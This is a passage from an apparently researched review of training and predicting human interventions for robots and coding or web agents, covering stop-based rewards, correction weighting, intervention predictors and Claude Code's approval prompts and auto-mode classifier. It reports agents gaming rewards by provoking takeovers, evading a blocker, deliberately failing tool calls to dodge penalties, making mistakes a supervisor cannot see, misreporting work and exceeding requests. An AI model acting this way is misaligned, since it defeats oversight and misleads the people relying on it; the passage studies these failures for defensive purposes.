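Each action is a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. The penalty is 0 if the robot's action and the person's action point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. At step 4 both the robot and the person steer left, so the penalty would be small. Li and colleagues report that a constant penalty worked less well in their driving simulator. Their version, HACO, depends more on the person's correction being right, a dependence RLIF was designed to avoid.

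### Corrections as examples to copy

The simplest use of a correction is to copy it. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) argues that people step in when a robot arm has trouble getting through a difficult part of a task, so corrections show both where that part is and how to get through it. The method gives corrections extra weight in training. Sirius, the human-gated system of Liu and colleagues, refines this by dividing the log into four classes. Its training loss for a step of class c is

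−w(c) × log π(a | s), where w(c) = P*(c) / P(c).

π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the recorded action, P(c) is the class's share of the log, and P*(c) is the share it should have in training. The next table uses an invented log.

| Class | Share of the log | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Last 15 robot steps before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
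| Other robot steps | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

The robot also copies its own unstopped actions, but with less weight. It ignores the steps before a takeover, so it never learns that they were bad. In tests, performance peaked when corrections made up half the training data. Giving corrections more weight leaves too little variety in the rest of the data. Liu and colleagues also turned the same classes into rewards, with 0.25 for corrections and −0.25 for the steps before them, and trained a policy by reinforcement learning on the fixed log. This policy did worse than weighted copying, which they attribute to the log having no failures, since the operator rescued every run.

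Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, apply a correction to situations the agent hasn't reached yet. Their method, PPL, predicts where a simulated car will go if it repeats its proposed action for ten steps, or one second, and draws the path on the supervisor's screen. If the supervisor takes over, PPL assumes that they would also prefer their own action a_h to the agent's action a_n in the first L predicted situations. For each such situation s̃, the loss is

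−log σ(β log π(a_h | s̃) − β log π(a_n | s̃)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.80 if the policy considers the agent's action eight times as likely as the person's, and 0.59 if it is the other way round. A second loss, −log π(a_h | s), makes the policy copy the correction in the situation where it took place.

The best L for driving was 4. A smaller L leaves too few dangerous situations in the training data, while with a larger L the correction is no longer appropriate, because a sharp turn that avoids a car now may hit something else half a second later. In tests with a trained program as the supervisor, 81% of drives succeeded with both losses, 42% with copying alone and 4% with preferences alone.

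Cai and colleagues also compared methods using human supervisors. Each method trained an agent for 10,000 steps, and the agent then drove new routes without help. The human drivers succeeded 95% of the time on the same test.

| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| Weighted copying (2020) | 5,200 | 23% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |
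| EIL | 6,900 | 1% |

PPL's lead is large, and Peng and Zhou also developed HACO, so they had no reason to run HACO badly. But if only PPL's supervisors saw the predicted path, part of the advantage may come from the display, which lets people step in before the mistake happens. All the tests ran in simulators, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the supervisor's corrections are good.

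The methods treat the log from the start of this section differently. For the table, we assume that EIL and Sirius both count the last two robot steps as leading up to the takeover.

| Method | Robot's mistake (15° right) | Robot's recovery (10° left) | Person's swerve (40° left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | Labels it bad | Labels it bad | Makes it the cheapest action |
| RLIF | −0.99 | −1 | 0, unless another stop follows |
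| Sirius | Ignores it | Ignores it | Copies it with extra weight |
| PPL | Doesn't use it | Ranks it below the swerve | Copies it, and prefers it in the next situations too |

Of the four methods, only RLIF doesn't teach the robot to swerve at the hedge. PPL is the most harmful because it also teaches the swerve in situations where the robot would already have been back on course. If the display had prompted the person to intervene at step 2, PPL would have been the best of the four, because it would have ranked a good correction above the actual mistake.

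### Corrections as guidance

Corrections as poor as this swerve seem to be common. In the robot arm study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the researchers measured the progress made in each takeover as

(steps to the goal at the start − steps to the goal at the end) / length of the takeover.

A ten-step takeover that starts 40 steps from the goal has a progress of 0.6 if it ends 34 steps away, and −0.5 if it ends 45 steps away. Progress was negative in 30.1% of takeovers and lower than the reference policy's in 83.0%. A robot that copies every correction will therefore copy many bad ones, although these figures may again undervalue takeovers by people who were heading for a different solution. Steering a simulated arm by watching two camera views is also harder than moving an object by hand.

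Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, therefore encourages the robot to try what the person did and lets the task reward determine whether it was a good idea. The robot gets a reward when it completes the task. Each step under human control earns a small bonus b as well. The system learns two value estimates:

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) ← r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

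Here r is the task reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the policy would take there. The bonus b is 0 when the robot is in control. The policy learns to choose actions with a high Q_opt, and a weak extra loss pushes it to copy corrections.

In the experiments without a pretrained model, b was 0.025 and γ was 0.99. If success is worth 1, an action that leads to the goal in 22 steps has a value of about 0.80. Adding 0.025 makes it look about three steps faster. The robot will therefore choose another action over the correction, despite the bonus, if it has found one that saves more than about three steps.

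The bonus would be dangerous with only one value estimate. Suppose a bad move makes the person take over for 20 steps. The discounted bonuses for those steps add up to about 0.45, and a single estimate could credit that total to the earlier bad move. An action that reaches the goal in 100 steps is worth only 0.37, so the robot would learn to make the bad move to get help. Q-OIL avoids this because Q_opt estimates future value with Q_task, which contains no bonuses, so each bonus counts only for the step that earned it.

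In a small grid world, an agent with a single estimate overvalued the whole area it had visited and got stuck. In simulated arm tasks, the agent with two estimates worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the agent with a single estimate got worse as the bonus grew.

Li and colleagues had warned of the same problem in driving, where an agent whose value estimate includes the person's help may leave the road so that the person takes over. In *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a car trained without a penalty for interventions tended to drive straight at the road boundary and succeeded in only 2% of tests. A version that kept the penalty but lacked another component succeeded in 85%. The result fits this explanation, but a car that had never learned to steer might behave the same way.

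As interventions become rarer, steps with a bonus make up less of Q-OIL's training data, so Teegavarapu and colleagues say the bonus fades by itself. But whenever the system draws an old correction from the data, the correction's target still includes the full bonus, so a slight preference for that correction can remain.

The hardest tests used two robot arms and a pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The researchers left this model unchanged and trained a small network to adjust its actions. The baseline used reinforcement learning and also learned by copying corrections. It differed from Q-OIL mainly because it had no bonus.

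| Task and measure | Baseline | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Bag assembly: full task completed | 0% | 50% |
| Bag assembly: takeovers in training | 36 | 17 |
| Bag assembly: training steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Coffee pouring: full task completed | 30% | 70% |
| Coffee pouring: training steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

In bag assembly, the robot had to pick up a bottle and push it into the side pocket of a backpack. Q-OIL completed this in 15 of 30 tests and the baseline in none. That difference is too large to be explained by chance in the tests, but it could be due to chance in training, since the takeover counts appear to come from a single training run per method. The number of takeovers fell by 53%, but the share of steps under human control fell by only 28%, so the average takeover was about 50% longer if the runs were equally long. The coffee task had only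 ten tests per method, too few to rule out chance.

Q-OIL helps most when corrections are poor. When simulated supervisors always succeeded, copying them worked about as well as Q-OIL. Q-OIL also needs a task reward, unlike EIL, RLIF, Sirius and PPL.

### Avoiding stops without avoiding harm

The main objection to training on stops is that an agent may learn what its supervisor fails to notice instead of what is acceptable. Suppose a delivery robot trained with RLIF has three options, with chances invented for this example.

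| Action | Harmful? | Chance of a stop | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives through a flower bed | Yes | 90% | −0.90 |
| Brakes late but safely at a kerb | No | 20% | −0.20 |
| Scrapes a parked car on the side the camera doesn't show | Yes | 5% | −0.05 |

The robot will scrape the car rather than brake late. EIL would label the unnoticed scrape as good enough, and Sirius would train the robot to copy it. PPL learns only from interventions, so it wouldn't correct the scrape either.

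The experiments support only parts of this argument. RLIF's policies got worse when the simulated supervisor judged badly, and in a simulation by Spencer and colleagues, an agent with an overly tolerant supervisor hardly learned anything. Both results show that poor supervision produces a poor agent, but neither shows that the agent moves towards harm the supervisor misses. RLIF's walking robot, however, did very well at its real task with stops as its only reward, so avoiding stops can lead to good behaviour if the supervisor steps in at the right moments.

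The Road Runner agent of Saunders and colleagues did move towards the one kind of death its overseer missed, but that overseer was a trained network, and the game rewarded the agent for dying. Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer*, discussed in AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (March 2026), describes a case from commercial use. Composer is a coding agent that Cursor trains on data from its users. The developers had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid request to use a tool, such as one for reading a file. The agent learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail, because it then got no negative reward. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This shows that an agent can learn to avoid a penalty without getting better at its work, but the penalties came from user feedback, not from stops.

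A direct test would give a simulated supervisor a known blind spot, train an agent on the supervisor's stops, and count the agent's harmful actions in the blind spot before and after training.

### What a falling intervention rate shows

If the objection is right, a falling intervention rate could hide the problem. The rate is

u × c + (1 − u) × f,

where u is the share of steps that are unacceptable, c is the share of these that the supervisor stops, and f is the share of acceptable steps they stop needlessly. The first row of the table repeats the supervisor from the section on flawed records, who stops 63% of unacceptable steps and 1.4% of acceptable ones. The other rows show two possible results of training.

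| Agent | Unacceptable steps per 1,000 | Share of these stopped | Intervention rate | Unacceptable steps missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 63% | 4.5% | 18.5 |
| Makes fewer mistakes | 10 | 63% | 2.0% | 3.7 |
| Makes mistakes that are harder to notice | 50 | 14% | 2.0% | 43 |

In both cases the supervisor steps in less than half as often, but in the last row more than twice as much harm gets through as before. The falling rate shows that the person spends less effort on stepping in, as long as the tasks and the person's standards stay the same. It is evidence of a better agent only when combined with a separate measure of performance. Luo and colleagues measured the success rate of their pen-turning hand, which rose as interventions fell.

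Inserting known failures can reveal an inattentive supervisor, but it wouldn't help here. The supervisor in the last row is as attentive as before and would still stop 63% of the old mistakes.

### Replies to the objection

One option is to keep a task reward separate from the stops, as Q-OIL does, so that the agent has to finish the task and can't do well by standing still or asking endless questions. This protects only against harm that the reward measures. For example, a robot rewarded only for delivering a parcel still gets the full reward if it scrapes a car on the way.

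Auditors can also check a random sample of unstopped steps for harm. In the table, about 4.4% of unstopped steps are unacceptable for the agent with hidden mistakes, and about 0.4% for the agent that improved. If auditors check 100 of these steps from each agent and recognise every unacceptable one, they have about a 1% chance of finding none for the agent with hidden mistakes and about a 68% chance for the agent that improved. A fairly small audit can therefore distinguish two agents with the same intervention rate. The auditors need information that the supervisor lacked, such as a look at the parked cars, or they will miss the same mistakes.

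Developers can also collect fresh human labels after each round of training. People who didn't supervise the agent should label random steps, including those where nobody stopped it. Adding these labels to the training data corrects some of the errors in the log, but the agent can then learn to satisfy the new judgements without improving. Developers should therefore keep some of the labels out of training and use them to test whether the agent has improved.

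## Predicting interventions in web and coding agents

Software agents are easier to log than robots, because most of what they see and do is already text, code or screenshots. The harder task is deciding which user responses count as interventions. A user may halt the agent, complain after it has finished, quietly fix its work, or click "approve" without reading. A predictor trained on one type of response may not work for another.

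### 400 web sessions

Guo and colleagues built a dataset, CowCorpus, to train intervention predictors for web agents. They asked 20 people to do 20 web tasks each with CowPilot, a Chrome extension. Its agent highlights each proposed click or text entry on the page, then carries it out unless the user pauses the agent. The user can take over at any time and hand control back later. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and each participant chose the other ten. The 400 sessions contain 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps.

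The second total is doubtful, because the paper also reports averages of 1.6 human steps per standard task and 0.9 per free task, which would add up to only about 500 steps. The sessions may be more successful than ordinary use, because participants could try a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit.

People intervened for three reasons. Some corrected mistakes, such as the agent choosing a location filter before it had finished searching for a product. Some wanted the agent to respect a preference, such as shoes under $100. Others helped the agent with things it couldn't operate reliably, such as captchas and drop-down menus. Guo and colleagues don't say how common each reason was, although this affects how well a predictor can do. A predictor can learn to call the user when a captcha appears on the page, but the log doesn't contain preferences the user has never mentioned.

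The researchers also sorted participants into four groups by how they shared control with the agent. They left one group out of the training and test data because it had no interventions. A real web agent will also have users who never intervene, and every time it prompts them it raises a false alarm. The test therefore probably makes the predictors look more precise than they would be in use.

### An accuracy gain that silence would match

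Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, on 1,247 steps. For each step, the model had to output whether the agent should ask the user or continue. Users had intervened at 37 of the 251 test steps, which came from other sessions.

The paper's headline result is that fine-tuning raised accuracy by 61.4–63.4 percentage points, from 23.9% to 85.3% for Gemma and from 18.3% to 81.7% for LLaVA. But a rule that never predicts an intervention matches fine-tuned Gemma's 85.3%.

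The untuned models were very easy to beat. Gemma flagged about 220 of the 251 steps, so it could gain most of the 61 points just by flagging fewer steps. LLaVA's scores imply that it often gave neither of the two permitted answers, including at 29 of the 37 interventions. Part of its gain must have come from learning the answer format.

The next table shows what the predictors caught. The counts follow from the paper's precision and recall figures.

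| Predictor | Steps flagged | Interventions caught | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
| Flags every step | 251 | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.257 |
| Gemma, untuned | About 220 | 34 | About 190 | 23.9% | 0.264 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 16 | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.302 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 95 | 21 | 74 | 64.1% | 0.318 |

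Fine-tuned Gemma predicted interventions better than chance. Eight of its 16 flags were correct, and 16 random flags would catch eight or more interventions only about once in a thousand tries. But it missed 29 of the 37 interventions in the test, and with so few to measure, its true recall could be anywhere from about 11% to 37%.

Without any fine-tuning, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher F1 than Gemma. The paper's main comparison omits this result because it only shows the commercial models run without examples or reasoning, where Gemini's F1 was 0.286. The two models suit different uses, since Gemini would raise about seven false alarms for every two interventions it caught, while Gemma would raise few false alarms but miss most interventions. The commercial models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

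### A score for timing

Since F1 ignores near misses, Guo and colleagues designed the *Perfect Timing Score* to give credit for good timing. For each real intervention it is

PTS = σ(I − Σ α d_i²) / σ(1),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). I is 1 if the model flagged the exact step and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every false alarm before the intervention, d_i is how many steps too early it came, and α is 0.2. Dividing by σ(1) gives a perfect prediction a score of 1. Some examples:

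| Steps the model flags | Value inside σ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The right step only | 1 | 1.00 |
| The right step, and one two steps earlier | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Only the step before the right one | −0.2 | 0.62 |
| The right step, and one five steps earlier | 1 − 5 = −4 | 0.02 |
| None | 0 | 0.68 |

Under the formula, a model that never flags anything scores 0.68, more than a model that warns one step early. However, the paper reports a score of 0 for a model that never flags. The researchers may have assigned 0 whenever a model had raised no flag by the time of the intervention, but neither the main text nor the appendix mentions such a rule. Without it, no one can reproduce the scores from the formula.

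The score also has problems that such a rule wouldn't solve. A false alarm five steps before the intervention almost cancels a perfect prediction, while one just before it lowers the score very little, although both interrupt the user once. False alarms after the last intervention, or in a session without interventions, don't lower the score at all.

Fine-tuned Gemma had the best timing score, 0.303, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.293 without fine-tuning. With only 37 interventions in the test, that difference is far too small to show which model has better timing. When Claude reasoned before answering, its score fell to 0.164. Guo and colleagues suggest that people intervene intuitively and that reasoning makes a model hesitate. The drop could also come from a few early false alarms, which can change this score a lot.

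### The user study

Guo and colleagues then built predictors into the browser extension. The new version, PlowPilot, prompts the user only when it predicts an intervention. Four of the original 20 participants and 12 new ones tried it. All 16 did ten standard tasks and ten of their own, then answered six questions on a seven-point scale. Their ratings were on average 36.8% better than the original participants' ratings of CowPilot.

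The paper calls this an increase in usefulness, but the six questions also cover effort, control, speed and whether the agent followed the user's preferences. Percentages are a poor way to compare such ratings. For example, agreement that the agent made people faster rose from 4.05 to 5.25, a 30% increase. On a scale from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same change would be a 39% increase.

The results are all ratings, with no counts of errors, interventions or completed tasks, so they don't show whether PlowPilot saved work or prevented mistakes. The 12 new participants had never used the older version, so they couldn't compare the two. The researchers found no significant difference between their ratings and those of the four returning participants, but four people are too few for a reliable check. For two of the six questions, the researchers report only p > 0.01, so those differences may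 have been significant at the usual 5% level.

PlowPilot may have received better ratings because it prompted people less often, rather than because it predicted when they would intervene. The same agent carried out the tasks in both versions, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the gains came solely from predicting interventions. But the study did not include a version that prompted people equally rarely at random moments, which they might have liked just as much.

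### Stops and complaints in coding sessions

In a precursor to this task, *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict which code suggestions a programmer would reject, so that a tool offering them as the programmer types could hold them back. Doing nothing rejects a code suggestion but lets a coding agent continue, so a user's inattention to an agent can be mistaken for approval.

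*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public record of people working with coding agents. By September 2026, it had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code projects. The developers had all installed a tool that saves their conversations with the agent and links them to the code they later *commit*, or add to the project's permanent history. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

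In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does in response. In one example, a user asked for a change to a project's README file, and the agent started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. In another 45.7% of turns, users *pushed back* after the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken.

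Pushback is probably so much more common than stops because agents are fast. The median turn lasts about 20 seconds, so the user has little time to notice a mistake and react. Pushback provides ten times as many labels as stops, but they are less precise. Each user message led to about nine tool calls on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and a complaint at the end often doesn't show which call was wrong. If a predictor has to judge each tool call rather than each turn, the base rate of stops falls from 4.5% to about 0.5%.

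Baumann and colleagues found that the command Claude Code uses to finish a plan and ask to start work makes up 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last tool call before 14.7% of interruptions. Some of these interruptions may simply be users rejecting a plan when asked to approve it. A predictor could use this pattern, but it would be of little help in finding a dangerous command in the middle of a long turn.

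The records also omit some of the strongest objections. If a developer throws away all of an agent's work, nothing is committed, so the session never enters the dataset. Other developers fix the code themselves without telling the agent. Users deleted about 30% of agent-written code before committing the rest, and *SWE-Touch* (2026) found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions. Some of those changes were probably ordinary work, but others must have been corrections that a search for pushback would miss.

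### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the content of such complaints in 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from SWE-chat. A language model searched each session for cases where the developer objected to something the agent did. A second pass discarded almost half of these for lack of evidence, which left 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of them and accepted 93%. An episode can belong to more than one row of the table.

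| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit rule | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread the request | 27.0% | Built infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Claimed that an upload had succeeded when it hadn't |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Caused a compilation error |
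| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% | Treated a fault in one file as a cache problem |
| Did more than asked | 10.2% | Changed code when the developer wanted an explanation |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% | Used the wrong path |

The first row is the most promising for a stop predictor, because the rule is already in the conversation and the predictor can compare the proposed action with it. Misread requests are harder, since in 44% of them the developer had left out something important. A predictor that checks actions before they run can't do much about false reports, because the agent makes them after acting.

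Past complaints may also help with prediction. If a session contained a problem, the next session in the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. Some developers may complain more than others, so a predictor that uses this history could partly be learning who complains more.

Most of these episodes did little damage. In 90.5%, the developer lost only effort and trust, and in another 8.4% the damage was easy to reverse. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to undo, such as deleting uncommitted work. A predictor trained on these records could learn a lot about what annoys developers, but 11 examples are far too few for it to learn to predict such lasting damage.

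Tang and colleagues also report that 91.5% of the problems with a visible solution needed the developer to push back. This figure is high partly because they counted a problem only if the developer objected, which leaves out mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained.

The base rate also depends heavily on how an objection is defined. Tang and colleagues found about 0.05 episodes per turn in command-line sessions, most of them from SWE-chat, but they cite a pushback rate of 41% from SWE-chat's first release. Their rate is lower because they required quoted evidence and could count several complaints about the same problem as one episode. A predictor that is well calibrated for one definition would be wrong by a factor of about eight for the other.

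### Labels from a language model

HiSentinel, the predictor in *Learning When and How to Intervene* (September 2026), checks each action a coding agent proposes. It then allows the action, redirects the agent by withholding the action and giving advice, or pauses to ask the user for missing information or permission. The paper doesn't rely on what users happened to do.

The training and test data contain 6,923 proposed actions. GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, received each action and what happened next, and judged whether intervening would have made the agent more likely to complete its task. People then reviewed 2,252 proposed interventions and rejected 25.3% of them. This review could remove needless interventions but not add any that GPT-5.5 had missed. Many of the pause examples come from moments in SWE-chat when the agent asked the user a question. None of the labels marks a moment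 when a human stopped the agent, so HiSentinel estimates whether GPT-5.5, knowing what happened next, would judge that someone should step in.

In use, the predictor has no hindsight, so the researchers trained it with a teacher that does. The teacher is a larger model that sees the outcome, and the student is a small one that sees only the task, the history x and the proposed action. The student's loss is

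−log p(y | x) + λ m τ² KL(teacher ‖ student).

The first term trains the student to predict the correct label y. The second pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, using KL to measure the difference. The weight λ is at most 0.25, and τ = 2 makes both sets of probabilities less extreme. The switch m is 1 only if seeing the outcome raised the teacher's probability for the correct label. For example, if the right answer is to intervene, and the teacher gives this a probability of 0.9 with the outcome and 0.6 without it, m is 1. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, m is 0 and only the first term applies to that example.

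The larger student, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.79 for interventions, compared with 0.38 for the best method that only prompted the same model. About a quarter of the actions in the data call for an intervention, so flagging every action would score about 0.39. HiSentinel reproduces GPT-5.5's audited judgements well.

This doesn't make HiSentinel a better stop predictor than the ones Guo and colleagues trained. Written criteria are probably easier to learn than the habits of 20 people, and the dataset favours decisive moments over routine steps. HiSentinel recognized pauses especially well, with an F1 of 0.93 compared with 0.66 for redirections. This may be partly because the questions to users came from real conversations, while about two thirds of the data came from other collections of agent runs, so the model could have learned to recognize the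 source. In a separate benchmark of failed coding runs, it found the exact step of the decisive error only 9.8% of the time.

Agents also completed more tasks with HiSentinel, which is better evidence than the recognition scores. The coding model Qwen3-Coder solved 22 of 50 programming tasks with it and 15 without it. On 100 tasks with missing information, where a language model played the user, the number solved rose from 23 to 33. Two other agents gained between 3 and 10 percentage points.

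The first gain is the net result of eight tasks that succeeded only with HiSentinel and one that succeeded only without it. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Another result gives more reason for caution. A version designed to save time reused earlier computations and should have given nearly the same answers, but small numerical differences changed a few of its decisions. It solved 18 tasks instead of 22, which erased more than half of the original gain.

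HiSentinel intervened 242 times in those 50 tasks. The researchers judged 109 interventions beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. Versions that raised fewer false alarms but missed more necessary interventions solved fewer tasks, perhaps because a coding agent can ignore bad advice but not the effects of a bad action. The tests measured whether agents completed more tasks, but not whether a human supervisor would have less to do.

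### Approval prompts

For a long time, Claude Code asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Each answer is a human decision about one proposed action, which seems to be the kind of data a stop predictor needs. Unlike a 0 in a driving log, a "yes" shows that someone responded, though they may not have read the question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

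Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and users should approve them, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they are willing to say no, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command to list files.

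An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files may be more careful. Low stakes are less likely to explain the fall over the session, because the testers had just as little to lose at the beginning.

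Anthropic compared the testers with *auto mode*, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude Code tries another approach or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row it goes back to asking for approval. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only 6 that it had allowed.

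These figures come from the company that sells the product, and they don't show how often the classifier blocks harmless actions. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarized an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, compared with 11% in the experiment with testers.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and a language model graded the harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

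### Whether a habitual "yes" is consent

We can use the experiment to estimate how much an approval reveals about a command. Suppose users reject 3% of harmless commands, in line with the overall rejection rate, and react to dangerous ones as the testers did.

| User's answer | If the command is dangerous | If it is harmless | Odds of danger multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 13.6% | 3% | 4.5 |
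| Yes | 86.4% | 97% | 0.89 |
| Yes, after 50 or more prompts | 95% | 97% | 0.98 |

If one command in 100 is dangerous, a "yes" from the user lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only to 0.89%, or to 0.98% if the user has already answered 50 prompts. A "no" raises it to about 4.4%. The "no" answers are therefore much more useful as training data, even though some only express a preference.

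A quick "yes" to a prompt doesn't show that the user judged the command, even when approving without reading is a reasonable choice. Suppose one command in 10,000 does damage that takes ten hours to repair, and reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds. Reading every prompt would then save at most 3.6 seconds of repair per command on average, which is less than the time spent reading. A user who approves without reading has accepted the risk, which is a kind of consent, but hasn't decided whether the particular command should run. A stop predictor has to learn from those decisions. If it is trained on unread approvals, it will count a command that deleted a database as one the user wanted.

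Permission rules widen the gap. About 43% of people who use Claude Code from the command line have a rule that lets it run any program in a language such as Python without asking. Someone who creates such a rule for Python to run a test script has also approved any Python program that deletes their files. Commands covered by the rule don't trigger a prompt, so the log doesn't record an approval for each one.

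Users' behaviour also changes with experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on an earlier Anthropic study. A summary of the same study on jc-aiwiki puts the share at over 40% for experienced users, who also interrupt more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for beginners. Experienced users may be moving from robot-gated to human-gated supervision, watching for trouble instead of approving each step. Anthropic's own text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that some may just be adjusting the default settings to their taste. In either case, interruptions are probably better training data than approvals, because a user has to notice something before interrupting.

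Predicting what a user would allow is different from blocking harmful actions, which is auto mode's task. The 85.1% accuracy that Wu and colleagues reached for data sharing would be poor for Claude Code's prompts, where always predicting "yes" is right 97% of the time. However, their invented scenarios could be an advantage for learning what people consent to, since someone asked about a single scenario has more reason to think about it than someone who wants to get past their fiftieth prompt.

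Approval records will probably become scarcer. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. When auto mode's classifier allows an action, the user isn't asked about it, so developers get no answer to learn from. As with other predictors in use, developers could still ask users about a random sample of the allowed actions, and users might read these prompts more carefully because there would be so few.

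## Whether a predictor works for another agent, supervisor or task

Human stops are expensive to collect, so developers have good reason to reuse an existing predictor for a different agent, supervisor or task. A predictor can still work after one of these changes but not the others. For example, one that detects when a robot is about to leave the sidewalk may work whichever policy is steering, but it would be useless in a warehouse.

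### Another agent

The clearest success is the Pong blocker of Saunders and colleagues. They trained it on a person's decisions about one agent, then used it with others. Some of these had different network designs or settings, one learned by a different method, and they had previously rewarded one for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and the agents still mastered the game.

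This was an easy test, because a paddle near the bottom of the screen looks the same whichever agent moves it. The agent that sought out the forbidden zone also tested the blocker less than it might seem. It had learned to go there in a modified game, and ordinary Pong gives no points for entering the zone, so it gained nothing by getting past the blocker. The Road Runner agent did gain points by getting past its blocker, and it found a way to do so.

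*Learning When and How to Intervene* reports the broadest test for software agents. Its predictor, HiSentinel, learned mostly from a language model's judgements rather than from human stops. The table shows how many tasks three coding agents solved with and without the larger version of HiSentinel.

| Coding agent | 50 programming tasks | 100 tasks with missing information | Net reduction in failures |
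|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 15 → 22 | 23 → 33 | 20% and 13% |
| Devstral | 10 → 15 | 19 → 27 | 13% and 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 → 33 | 58 → 61 | 15% and 7% |

Devstral is probably the best test of whether HiSentinel transfers to another agent. Qwen3-Coder hardly counts as another agent, because it was also HiSentinel's teacher. Claude isn't entirely new to HiSentinel either, since about a third of the dataset came from SWE-chat, where most sessions used Claude Code.

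Sonnet's gain was only three tasks in each test. If HiSentinel had no effect and exactly three results changed, all three would change in the same direction one time in four. But all four results for Devstral and Sonnet are positive, so some benefit is plausible. With HiSentinel, Sonnet used 58% more text tokens on the programming tasks and 74% more on the others, while Devstral used about 15% more.

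### Another supervisor

Guo and colleagues tested whether a predictor tuned to one style of web user works for another. They compared three groups. "Hands-on" users stepped in often and regularly passed control back and forth. "Collaborative" users stepped in earlier and briefly, then let the agent continue. "Takeover" users rarely stepped in, usually did so late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. They trained a separate version of their smaller model for each group and tested every version on all three.

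For hands-on and collaborative users, the version trained on their own group had the best timing score, but for takeover users, the hands-on version did best. Guo and colleagues attribute the takeover result to a lack of data, because that group had only 11 intervention steps out of 131, compared with 37 out of 296 for the hands-on group. They suggest that people who rarely step in could benefit from a model trained on people who often do.

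That is a reasonable way to start, but the evidence for it is very limited. About one in six steps in the dataset was in the test set, so the takeover group probably had only about two interventions there. With so few, a single early false alarm could easily change which version ranks first. To find out whether style or the amount of data matters more, researchers would need to train each version on the same number of interventions.

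The experiment also didn't test the predictors on new people. Guo and colleagues divided the data by session, so the same person could appear in both training and test data. A developer can't assign a new user to a group without first recording how that user intervenes.

Wang and Zhou's driving model worked for new people, but it relied mainly on urgency, which most drivers react to similarly. A predictor that relies on one person's preferences, such as for a brand of toothpaste, is much less likely to work for someone else.

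### Another task

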